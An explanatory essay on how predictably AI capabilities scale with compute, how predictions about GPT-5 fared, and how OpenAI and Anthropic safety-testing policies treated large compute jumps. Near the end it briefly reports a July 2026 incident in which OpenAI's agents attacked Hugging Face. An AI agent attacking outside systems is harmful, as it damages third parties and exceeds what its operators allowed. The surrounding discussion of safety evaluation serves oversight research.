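Most tests are less dramatic than this, but many are still hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, the scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got steadily worse, or jumped.

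Small differences in set-up changed the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, models improved along a clean line in one study but went up and down in another. Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Some of the irregularity has a simpler explanation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend only because its models were too similar to each other.

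Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero, and A and α are constants fitted for each test. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test and a model with ten times the compute scores 60%. Then −ln Q has fallen from 0.693 to 0.511, or by 26%. Another tenfold increase cuts it by 26% again, to 0.377, which corresponds to a score of 69%, a gain of 9 points.

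They fitted this to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of larger models on twelve tests. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss was less accurate, because the errors in the two steps compound.

These results contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed, controlled the data mixture, and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, the range where a sudden jump would begin. Their largest model used only 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. An average error of 2 points when extrapolating that far is impressive, but it doesn't show how large the error would be at a hundred times the compute.

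More flexible methods are somewhat more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves.

Methods for predicting scores often assume fixed training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a result that loss corresponds to ability even across changes of size and network design, provided the pre-training data stay the same. Those data almost certainly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and post-training changed as well. The best prediction methods therefore estimate the effect of a hundred times more compute with the same data and training methods, whereas people expected about half or more of GPT-5's increase in effective compute to come from changes in method.

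### Small gains per step, large gains on long tasks

The arithmetic behind the five-digit sum matters more for tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Improving from 90% to 99% reliability per step, a gain of 9 points on a test of single steps, would raise the success rate on a 20-step task from 12% to 82%.

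Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this into a formula for the longest task a model completes at a chosen success rate s:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 | 223 |

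Once reliability is high, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% extends that length from 69 steps to 138. Time horizons can therefore keep growing exponentially while scores on short questions barely change.

If, for illustration, errors per step shrink in proportion to the reducible loss, a hundredfold increase in effective compute would move a model along this table from a 10% error rate per step to 4.4%. Its success rate over 20 steps would rise from 12% to 41%, and the length of task it completes half the time would grow 2.3-fold. On the same assumption, going from 90% to 99% reliability per step would take about 400,000 times the compute.

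Boaz Barak made a similar point in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), before any of these models came out. He wrote that a model with a 5% error rate may go off course in a conversation of more than 20 steps, and that gaining the last few points of reliability usually takes a disproportionate increase in scale. The arithmetic in the 90%-to-99% example is correct, but the example may overstate what a hundredfold increase achieves through pre-training alone. GPT-5's measured time horizon is 25 times GPT-4's, much more than 2.3 times, and reasoning training is the obvious candidate to explain the difference.

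Experiments by Sinha and colleagues support that. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then gave them words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but even the best model that answered without reasoning, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, with no sign of diminishing returns over the few sizes available.

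The models' error rate also rose as the task went on. By planting mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the researchers showed that a model makes more errors when it sees its own earlier ones. Scaling up the models didn't fix this, but reasoning did. Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could execute in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't execute even four, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, could execute over 100.

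So the error rate isn't constant in this experiment, and on realistic tasks it may change in the opposite direction. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that a model has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in the time a human would take. In that case, the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% time horizon. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that it was between a quarter and a sixth. That fits a failure rate that falls as the task goes on, and Ord has since withdrawn his hypothesis for that reason.

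*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) challenges the new reading too. If some tasks are harder than others for a given model, it fails most of the hard ones early, and the attempts still running are mostly on easy ones. The failure rate then appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. Running the same task many times can separate the two explanations, but comparing tasks of different lengths can't. Until someone does this for the leading models, pⁿ is useful for showing why performance on long tasks can improve suddenly, but poor for calculating a particular model's time horizon.

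### Converting compute into human ability

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations of skill within a human profession. If ability follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average outperforms 84% of their colleagues, and someone two above outperforms 98%. Greenblatt assumes that the developer uses part of each tenfold gain to run three times as many copies, 1.25 times as fast. The improvement in skill would presumably be larger if the whole gain went into quality.

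His main evidence is the exam results that OpenAI published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He converted each model's percentile among human test-takers into standard deviations and took the difference:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without image input, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 1.9 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 |
| SAT reading and mathematics | 0.5 |

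On average across the exams, GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times GPT-3.5's effective compute, which gives a gain of about 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The result depends a good deal on which exams are included. In the same results, GPT-4's percentile on the GRE writing test was no higher than GPT-3.5's, while on the bar exam it rose from about the 10th to about the 90th, a gain of 2.6 standard deviations.

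He also looked at OpenAI's reasoning models. From o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3, each model was about one standard deviation better than the last at competitive programming and at the AIME mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the earlier step was similar. But these are increases in reinforcement learning compute, and if Ord's exchange rate is right, a tenfold increase is equivalent to only about 2.2 times the pre-training compute. The gain would then be equivalent to 3 standard deviations per tenfold increase in pre-training compute, on the two kinds of task that suit reasoning training best.

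Greenblatt got higher figures from two looser comparisons. The correlation between brain size and IQ in humans gave 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, gave 2 to 4, or perhaps 1 if the program isn't allowed to search ahead during play. He gives the brain comparison little weight, but it raises his estimate somewhat.

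A hundredfold increase in effective compute is two tenfold increases. At 1.2 standard deviations each, or 2.4 in total, they would take a model from the level of the median professional to about the 99th percentile, or from the 10th percentile to the 87th. If each tenfold increase added only 0.5 standard deviations, a model that started at the median would reach the 84th percentile. If each added 2, it would be better than all but about 1 in 30,000 professionals.

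Greenblatt describes his estimate as speculative, with "huge error bars", and considers an alternative based on rank, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute divides a model's rank in its profession by 20, so a hundredfold increase divides it by 400. In a profession of two million people, a model that starts around rank 320,000 ends up near rank 700 under the standard-deviation approach and near rank 800 under the rank approach. The two approaches differ much more at the top, where a model that starts at rank 2,700 would overtake every human under the first but only reach about seventh place under the second. Greenblatt suspects that rank is the better guide around the level of the best humans, and that standard deviations work better beyond it.

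The 2.4 figure is a rough guide for other reasons too. Exams measure only a small part of what professionals do. GPT-4's performance also varied widely between tests, from below the 5th percentile in competitive programming to near the 90th on the bar exam. Greenblatt also mixes two kinds of standard deviation, because SAT percentiles compare a model with everyone who takes the test, not with members of a profession. Finally, a single figure would only fit every task if ability rose evenly. GPT-4.5 improved much more on factual recall than on fixing software bugs, so a forecast of 1.2 standard deviations on everything would have been wrong about both.

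## What was the next generation expected to do, and what did GPT-5 do?

On the few measures that cover all three models, GPT-5 was roughly as big a step from GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3. Sam Altman had predicted a step of that size in March 2024. GPT-5 still disappointed many users, partly because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement through earlier models, o1 and o3.

### What people at OpenAI predicted

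Altman's first prediction is too vague to check. In November 2023 he said that GPT-3 was basically only good at writing text, GPT-3.5 was useful in five to eight categories, and GPT-4 worked reliably in dozens. He estimated that GPT-5 would work for "most things you might want to build", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Altman says today's AI will be "quaint" by 2024* (2023). He also said there was no guarantee that GPT-5 would work at all.

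In March 2024 he was more specific, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" compared with where OpenAI needed to get to. He expected the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to be "the same that was between 4 and 3", Fortune (2024) reported, but he didn't say how to measure it.

In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high school student, and said that "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" would come in the next couple of years. She didn't name a model. According to The Decoder, when asked for a date she replied, "A year and a half, let's say", which means about December 2025. Golec (2024), in the host college's article *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, wrote only that it might happen "in coming years". Around the same time, Microsoft's Kevin Scott said that the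 next generation of models would probably pass PhD qualifying exams.

Murati had predicted PhD-level expertise only for specific tasks, but when GPT-5 came out, Altman told journalists that it "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*).

### Aschenbrenner's predictions for the next models and for 2027

In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, called the previous year "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come" in a post that Willison (2024) reproduced.

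When he published his essays that June, the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, while people with a PhD in the relevant field scored about 80%. He expected the benchmark "to fall as well, in the next generation or two". He also wrote that AI systems would "outpace many college graduates" by 2025 or 2026.

His best-known claims are about 2027, not GPT-5. He thought a model could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by then. He pictured an agent that joins a company like a new employee, uses a computer as a person would, and works alone on a project for weeks. But in Situational Awareness he warned that "the error bars are large" and that progress might stop at "expert chatbots" instead of expert coworkers.

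Aschenbrenner also described how models might reach that level. In his account, unhobbling would let them use many more tokens coherently on one problem. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds, equivalent to about a few minutes of human thought. Tens of thousands would be like half a day's work, and millions like several months.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach credits him with predicting a type of model that did not exist yet. No such model was public when he made the prediction, but Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that spring and may have known what the company was developing.

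### Erdil's forecast for the end of 2025

Ege Erdil made the most precise forecast, in an article for Epoch AI in early 2025, just after xAI released Grok 3. He expected the next generation of models to use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times GPT-4's compute, and to improve at least as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5.

He measured progress in months of better methods. At the high end of his estimates, better methods doubled training efficiency every five months. A tenfold increase in compute equals 3.3 doublings, so it was equivalent to about 17 months of better methods. Methods would also improve for another ten months before the end of 2025, bringing the total to about 27 months of progress. That was more than the industry had made in the almost two years since GPT-4, during which training compute had barely grown.

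Erdil then listed what he expected by the end of the year:

- The best model would score 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, and about 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. (Both were his median forecasts.)
- AI would be superhuman at competitive programming but unable to write a compiler for a language as complex as Rust.
- Agents would reliably book a restaurant through a website, or search company filings for small firms with plenty of cash.
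- They would still fail to play most new video games from start to finish, repair a virtual machine's internet connection, or replace the music in a video using ordinary editing software.

He expected slower progress on agents because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills that evolved early in animals are often the hardest to give to machines. He thought staying on course over a long task was one of those skills, unlike mathematics.

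### What the sceptics expected

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had argued since 2022 that scaling alone would bring diminishing returns. In *Review of past predictions*, on 1 January 2025, he predicted with low confidence that the year might pass without a "GPT-5 level" model, which he defined as "a huge, across the board quantum leap forward as judged by community consensus". Instead, he thought there might be more models like o1, which would be good at tasks for which developers could create high-quality synthetic data but "only incrementally better than GPT-4" at others.

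Shortly before the launch, Marcus still predicted that GPT-5 would be "a lot better than GPT-4" and would "totally eclipse" it. He also made seven pessimistic predictions. GPT-5 would still make stupid and unpredictable errors, reason unreliably in long or complicated situations, and often invent facts. Programmers would be unable to connect its output dependably to other software. It would not be a general intelligence, the problem of aligning it with human values would remain unsolved, and scaling would be only part of the answer.

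At the end he revealed that he had copied nearly the whole essay from one he wrote about GPT-4 in December 2022, changing the 4 to a 5.

### How much the time horizon grew

According to Epoch AI, METR's 50% time horizon rose 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The step to GPT-5 was smaller, 25-fold instead of 36-fold, but it took 29 months instead of 34. The pace was therefore almost the same, with a doubling every 6.2 months compared with every 6.6 months. Epoch considers both steps consistent with the long-run trend.

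GPT-4's time horizon was a little over 5 minutes and GPT-5's was 137 minutes. The GPT-5 figure is much less certain than it looks. A commenter in tdko's forum thread on METR's results gives a 95% interval of 1 to 4.5 hours, so the increase could be from 11-fold to 50-fold even if GPT-4's figure is exact.

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, and the same two models came out at 3.5 and 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. According to METR (2026), the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Those two changes account for the difference:

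25 × 1.55 / 0.65 ≈ 60

METR had added longer tasks, while both models stayed the same. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The revised set should better measure models as strong as GPT-5 because it has more tasks near the limit of what they can do. A correction in March 2026 then lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20%. If GPT-5's figure fell by the full 20%, the increase would be about 49-fold.

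The 61-fold and 36-fold figures aren't comparable, because METR has no revised figure for GPT-3. Only the older set of figures allows a comparison of the two steps.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to unusual machine-learning problems and gets a similar result. It estimates a time horizon of 24 minutes for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, a 36-fold increase. These horizons are longer than METR's because the tasks are different, and the interval for GPT-4 is very wide, from 4 to 51 minutes.

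### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch's combined benchmark score, has no natural zero, so a ratio of two scores means nothing, but differences between them can be compared. Epoch AI gives these scores for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Release | ECI | Points above GPT-4 | Share of the rise to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | 2.5 | 10% |
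| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 16.5 | 68% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 | 11.4 | 47% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 21.0 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 24.2 | 100% |

The original GPT-3 can't be compared directly on the index, but InstructGPT, the version trained to follow instructions, scored 104.6. GPT-4 scored 21 points higher than InstructGPT, and GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. These scores suggest the two gains were about the same size, but the intervals are too wide to tell which was larger (80 to 112 for InstructGPT and 115 to 133 for GPT-4).

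The index also gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute raises scores. GPT-4.5 used about 12 times as much raw compute as GPT-4o and scored 7 to 9 points higher, depending on the version of GPT-4o. Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, by Erdil's account of xAI's launch event, and scored 8 points higher. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add 14 to 17 points. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 by more than that, although it probably used less raw compute than GPT-4.5.

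This conversion probably overstates the effect of compute, because newer methods also contributed to the gains. Erdil notes that some of Grok 3's gains came from xAI catching up with its competitors.

### Individual benchmarks

The table shows OpenAI's published scores for three of its models, which used tools only on SWE-bench Verified. It understates the full gain because it starts from GPT-4o instead of the original GPT-4.

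| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Advanced questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 53.6% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software projects | 30.7% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 69.1% | 82.9% | 84.2% |

(The AIME score for GPT-4o is from the 2024 competition and the other two are from 2025.)

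GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4o but only 1 to 6 points higher than o3. The gain over o3 was small partly because a model that already scores 89% can gain at most 11 points.

Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using benchmarks that were prominent at the time of each. It couldn't use the same tests for both, because later models had nearly perfect scores on most of the tests where GPT-3 had scored above zero. On MMLU, for instance, o3 reached 93%. Epoch AI therefore chose widely cited tests on which the earlier model of each pair had struggled, and found dramatic gains in both cases. Choosing tests this way favours large gains, but does so for both steps. Epoch AI acknowledges that its choice of tests was subjective and that it compared raw percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%.

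### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: same difference as from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | March 2024 | GPT-5 | About right |
| Aschenbrenner: faster progress than in GPT-4's first year | March 2024 | The following years | Right |
| Murati: PhD level on specific tasks | June 2024 | December 2025 | Right for exam questions |
| Aschenbrenner: GPQA falls | June 2024 | Next one or two generations | Right |
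| Aschenbrenner: AI outpaces many college graduates | June 2024 | 2025 or 2026 | Right for coursework |
| Aschenbrenner: AI researchers and coworkers | June 2024 | 2027 | Not due yet |
| Marcus: no leap that everyone recognises | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Right by his own test |
| Erdil: 90% on SWE-bench Verified | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, at about 81% |
| Erdil: 75% on FrontierMath | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, at about 40% |
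| Marcus: "a lot better than GPT-4" | Just before launch | GPT-5 | Right |

Aschenbrenner's remark about the slowest 12 months was accurate. In the year after GPT-4 came out, the best score on the ECI rose by less than one point, with Claude 3 Opus setting the new high. In the next year it rose by almost 16 points, with o1 in the lead.

The verdicts on PhD-level and graduate-level ability depend on what those phrases mean. GPT-5 scored above the 80% that Aschenbrenner gives for specialists on GPQA, as o3 already had. But answering set questions is a small part of a scientist's work. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* makes a similar distinction, saying that models have "absolutely" outpaced many graduates on homework and exams.

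Erdil overestimated progress on the tests for which he predicted scores. The highest SWE-bench Verified score that a developer reported in 2025 was 80.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and that December OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the main FrontierMath set. His forecast assumed that new models would have about ten times as many parameters as GPT-4o and cost two to three times as much to use. GPT-4.5 fits that description better than GPT-5 does, so he may have been wrong more about what companies would build than about what scale achieves.

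His broader claim did well. Between his forecast and the end of the year, the best ECI score rose by nearly 12 points, compared with 7 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at the end of the year.

He may have been too pessimistic about agents. He expected them to struggle with Pokémon games for some time, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished one in May 2025, with help from software a developer had built around it. Nobody seems to have tested the rest of his list systematically.

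Marcus's seven predictions mostly hold, but they were easy to satisfy. GPT-5 does make stupid errors and invent facts. The weakest prediction is the one about reliably connecting a model to other software. Programmers were already using models to operate databases and coding tools, though Marcus could argue that the models didn't do this reliably. The prediction about what historians will conclude in 2043 can't be checked yet. The same list fits both GPT-4 and GPT-5, which may mean that the underlying problems persist, as Marcus argues. It also means that we can't use the list to distinguish between two models whose time horizons differ by a factor of 25.

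### Why GPT-5 disappointed many users

People who had followed OpenAI's releases compared GPT-5 with o3, which was four months old. GPT-5 scored 3 points higher on the ECI, after earlier models had already gained 21 points. GPT-4 had scored 7 points higher than its own predecessor, GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT users had also had for only about four months. GPT-4 therefore gave users more than twice the improvement that GPT-5 did after a similar wait.

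This doesn't explain the reaction of ordinary users, most of whom had never tried o3. Altman said that before the launch fewer than 1% of free users, and 7% of subscribers to the basic paid plan, used a reasoning model on a given day. For the others, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Goldman notes that GPT-5 was the first reasoning model OpenAI had given to free users, so they should have noticed a large change.

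ChatGPT users got the benefit of GPT-5's extended reasoning only if their questions went to the reasoning setting rather than the faster one. Fortune reported that Altman had promised a unified system that "just works", and at launch an automatic switch decided whether GPT-5 would reason before answering. Josh You of Epoch AI wrote in a comment on tdko's thread that the two settings were models of the same size, and that developers who used GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface bypassed the switch. The switch also failed for part of the first day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

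OpenAI removed its older models from the menu at the same time. Marcus reports that 3,000 people successfully petitioned to get one of them back. Many had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, which the benchmarks in the tables above don't measure.

The gains were also uneven. Reasoning training had done little for creative fiction, so someone who used ChatGPT mainly for writing might have seen little change. In *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), the computer scientist David Bader called even the coding improvements "low-hanging fruit", because Anthropic's models had generally been better at coding than OpenAI's. He also discounted OpenAI's accuracy claims until large numbers of people had tried the model.

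### Was the step small or on trend?

GPT-5 looks like a small advance when compared with o3. Its time horizon was 137 minutes, only 1.5 times o3's 92. On the ECI, it led the best earlier model, o3-pro, by barely more than a point, well within the margin of error.

Critics added that benchmark gains weren't reaching people's work. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it. He says developers turned to tuning when bigger models stopped bringing the expected gains, and that this raised test scores without bringing the earlier leaps in practical ability. He quotes Marcus as saying that he doesn't hear many companies call the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024. Marcus is giving an impression rather than survey results, but the tests in the tables above can't refute it.

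OpenAI may have chosen a smaller model for GPT-5 because it was short of chips and GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. This explanation is at least as good as the harsher one, that two years of heavy spending had produced nothing bigger that OpenAI could call GPT-5.

GPT-5 was arguably on trend, because it came out only four months after o3. At METR's long-run rate, time horizons double about every seven months, so GPT-5's should have been 1.4 to 1.5 times o3's, which is what METR measured. OpenAI also released models more often in 2025 than in 2022, which made the improvement from one model to the next less noticeable.

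But progress had been faster than the long-run rate since 2024. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% around April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by less later that year. On METR's original tasks, horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024. At that rate, GPT-5 should have reached about 190 minutes, but METR measured 137. Excluding failures caused by faulty tasks raises the measurement to 161 minutes, a figure quoted in tdko's thread. One participant there concluded that the faster growth some people had expected from reasoning models had not held up, but the interval around GPT-5's measurement is wide enough to fit either the faster rate or the long-run one.

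GPT-5 was on the long-run trend and perhaps a little below the recent one. People who expected one dramatic release were right to be disappointed. But the hundredfold expectation was about the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that change was large.

### What later models add

Progress continued after GPT-5. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it considered an on-trend improvement. GPT-5.2 scored 152 on the ECI that December. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI.

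Astra is 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, or about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This is strong evidence that progress did not stall with GPT-5. Time horizons are less useful for tracking the latest models, because METR (2026) reports that even its revised set of tasks is nearly too easy for them.

None of this shows whether GPT-5 had a hundred times GPT-4's effective compute. Astra's score reflects whatever OpenAI did after August 2025, including a much larger training run. By the rough conversion above, another 17 points would take about another hundredfold increase in raw compute. Astra's hardware suggests a much smaller increase over GPT-5, unless its run was unusually long. Better methods and longer reasoning presumably account for the rest of the gain, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to separate their effects.

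## How did safety testing and law allow for large jumps in compute?

In 2023 OpenAI promised to repeat its safety tests whenever effective compute doubled, and Anthropic promised to do so whenever it grew fourfold. Neither company's current policy has such a rule. Lawmakers instead chose fixed thresholds of raw compute, 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe and 10²⁶ in the United States. GPT-5 probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-4.5 probably used more, although GPT-5 is more capable.

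All of these rules address the risk that a developer learns too late that its model is dangerous. Nobody can reliably forecast what new tasks a model will be able to do after a hundredfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a developer tests only the finished model and finds that it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer then has a model worth stealing, its staff may already be using it, and better security could take months to build.

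### OpenAI's rule of two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI planned to test for these dangers before, during and after training, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". It would test versions of the model without safeguards, including some trained specifically for the misuse in question. OpenAI would not release a model that still rated "high" on any danger with its safeguards in place. If a model still rated "critical", OpenAI would stop developing it, except to make it safer.

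OpenAI didn't define effective compute in the document or specify which model to count from. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post about the document, took the rule to mean effective *training* compute. People could still disagree about how to measure that. The reasoning training behind o1 was probably worth more than three doublings on some tests, but someone tracking FLOP would have seen none. The clause about breakthroughs would probably have covered o1, but only if somebody at OpenAI had recognised it as a breakthrough in time.

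The post's greater concern was that OpenAI had set its danger levels too high. This is fair, because frequent tests achieve little if a model has to be extremely dangerous before the results change anything.

### Anthropic's rule of four

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give a warning at the level of ability a model would reach with about a sixth of the effective compute needed to become dangerous. If a model triggered the warning and the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down the model's weights (its trained parameters) and consider deleting them.

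A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), or about 3.3 fourfold increases (log₄ 100). To see what the rules would have required, suppose a developer trains for 100 days at constant speed, using GPT-4's methods, and ends with 100 times GPT-4's compute. The run reaches GPT-4's total at the end of day 1 and adds the same amount each day after that.

| Rule | Tests during the run | Largest untested increase |
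|---|---|---|
| Every doubling | Days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 | 2 times |
| Every fourfold increase | Days 4, 16 and 64 | 4 times |
| Finished model only | None | 100 times |

The sixfold buffer is larger than the fourfold interval so that training can continue while the tests run. Suppose the model narrowly avoids a warning on day 4. It could become dangerous at six times that compute, on day 24. The next test, on day 16, would give a warning eight days before that. A developer that waited until day 100 to test again would have a model with about four times the compute needed to be dangerous.

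Eight days isn't long, since Anthropic expected serious tests to be very time-consuming. There is even less time early in the run. A model that narrowly avoided a warning on day 1 could become dangerous on day 6, two days after the next test. The tests may also underestimate a partly trained model, because it hasn't yet had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities, so Anthropic planned to do some fine-tuning before each test.

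Greenblatt roughly estimates that a doubling of effective compute is worth about 0.4 standard deviations of professional skill, a fourfold increase 0.7, and a hundredfold increase 2.4. If abilities improve smoothly, testing at every doubling or every fourfold increase is frequent enough to reveal the trend. If an ability appears suddenly, the whole jump could happen between two tests, but the developer would still find it sooner than by testing only at the end of the run.

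Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through measures such as prediction error on a set of test data. Reasoning training probably does little to reduce that error, so the fourfold rule could have missed much of GPT-5's improvement. The three-month rule gave better protection against missing it.

### What replaced the rules

Anthropic relaxed its policy in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company kept the fourfold rule but allowed six months of post-training improvements between tests instead of three, because the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be.

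The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has no compute rule. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

The changelog describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite and gives no specific reason for dropping the fourfold rule. Anthropic explains the wider change by arguing that if one company pauses while others continue with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. It has therefore withdrawn its promise to meet its strictest standards regardless of what competitors do.

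Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that this abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He is largely right. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, and says it would consider pausing in others. But the 2023 policy required a pause if there was a warning and safeguards were inadequate, whatever competitors were doing.

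The policy still uses effective compute in an example. One of Anthropic's danger thresholds is reached when AI's own contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. To illustrate a doubling, Anthropic supposes that compute and efficiency normally each grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years' progress in one would then be an 81-fold increase. A hundredfold increase in one year would therefore be alarming, but at the assumed normal rate it would take about 2.1 years, slightly less than the 2.4 years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

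OpenAI dropped its rule of two in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and didn't mention this in the list of changes. The new version applies to any release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, including every leading model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what such systems can do.

OpenAI explained why its testing had to change, but not why it removed the multiple. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". It therefore wanted automated tests that it could run at every release, with slower expert investigations to check them.

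That is a good reason not to rely on FLOP alone, but a weaker reason to remove the multiple, since effective compute is supposed to include gains from better methods. The difficulty of measuring effective compute may have mattered more, although neither company has said so.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The earlier rule, which called for tests at a fixed multiple of effective compute, did not depend on forecasts. Forecasts are least reliable for a large jump, which is when a test partway through would be most useful.

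Events in 2026 supported the case for earlier checks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited two reasons for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. One was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The other was preliminary evidence that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra might reach the critical level of cyberattack capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework to introduce safeguards earlier and strengthen them when it scaled up post-training.

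One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### Thresholds in law

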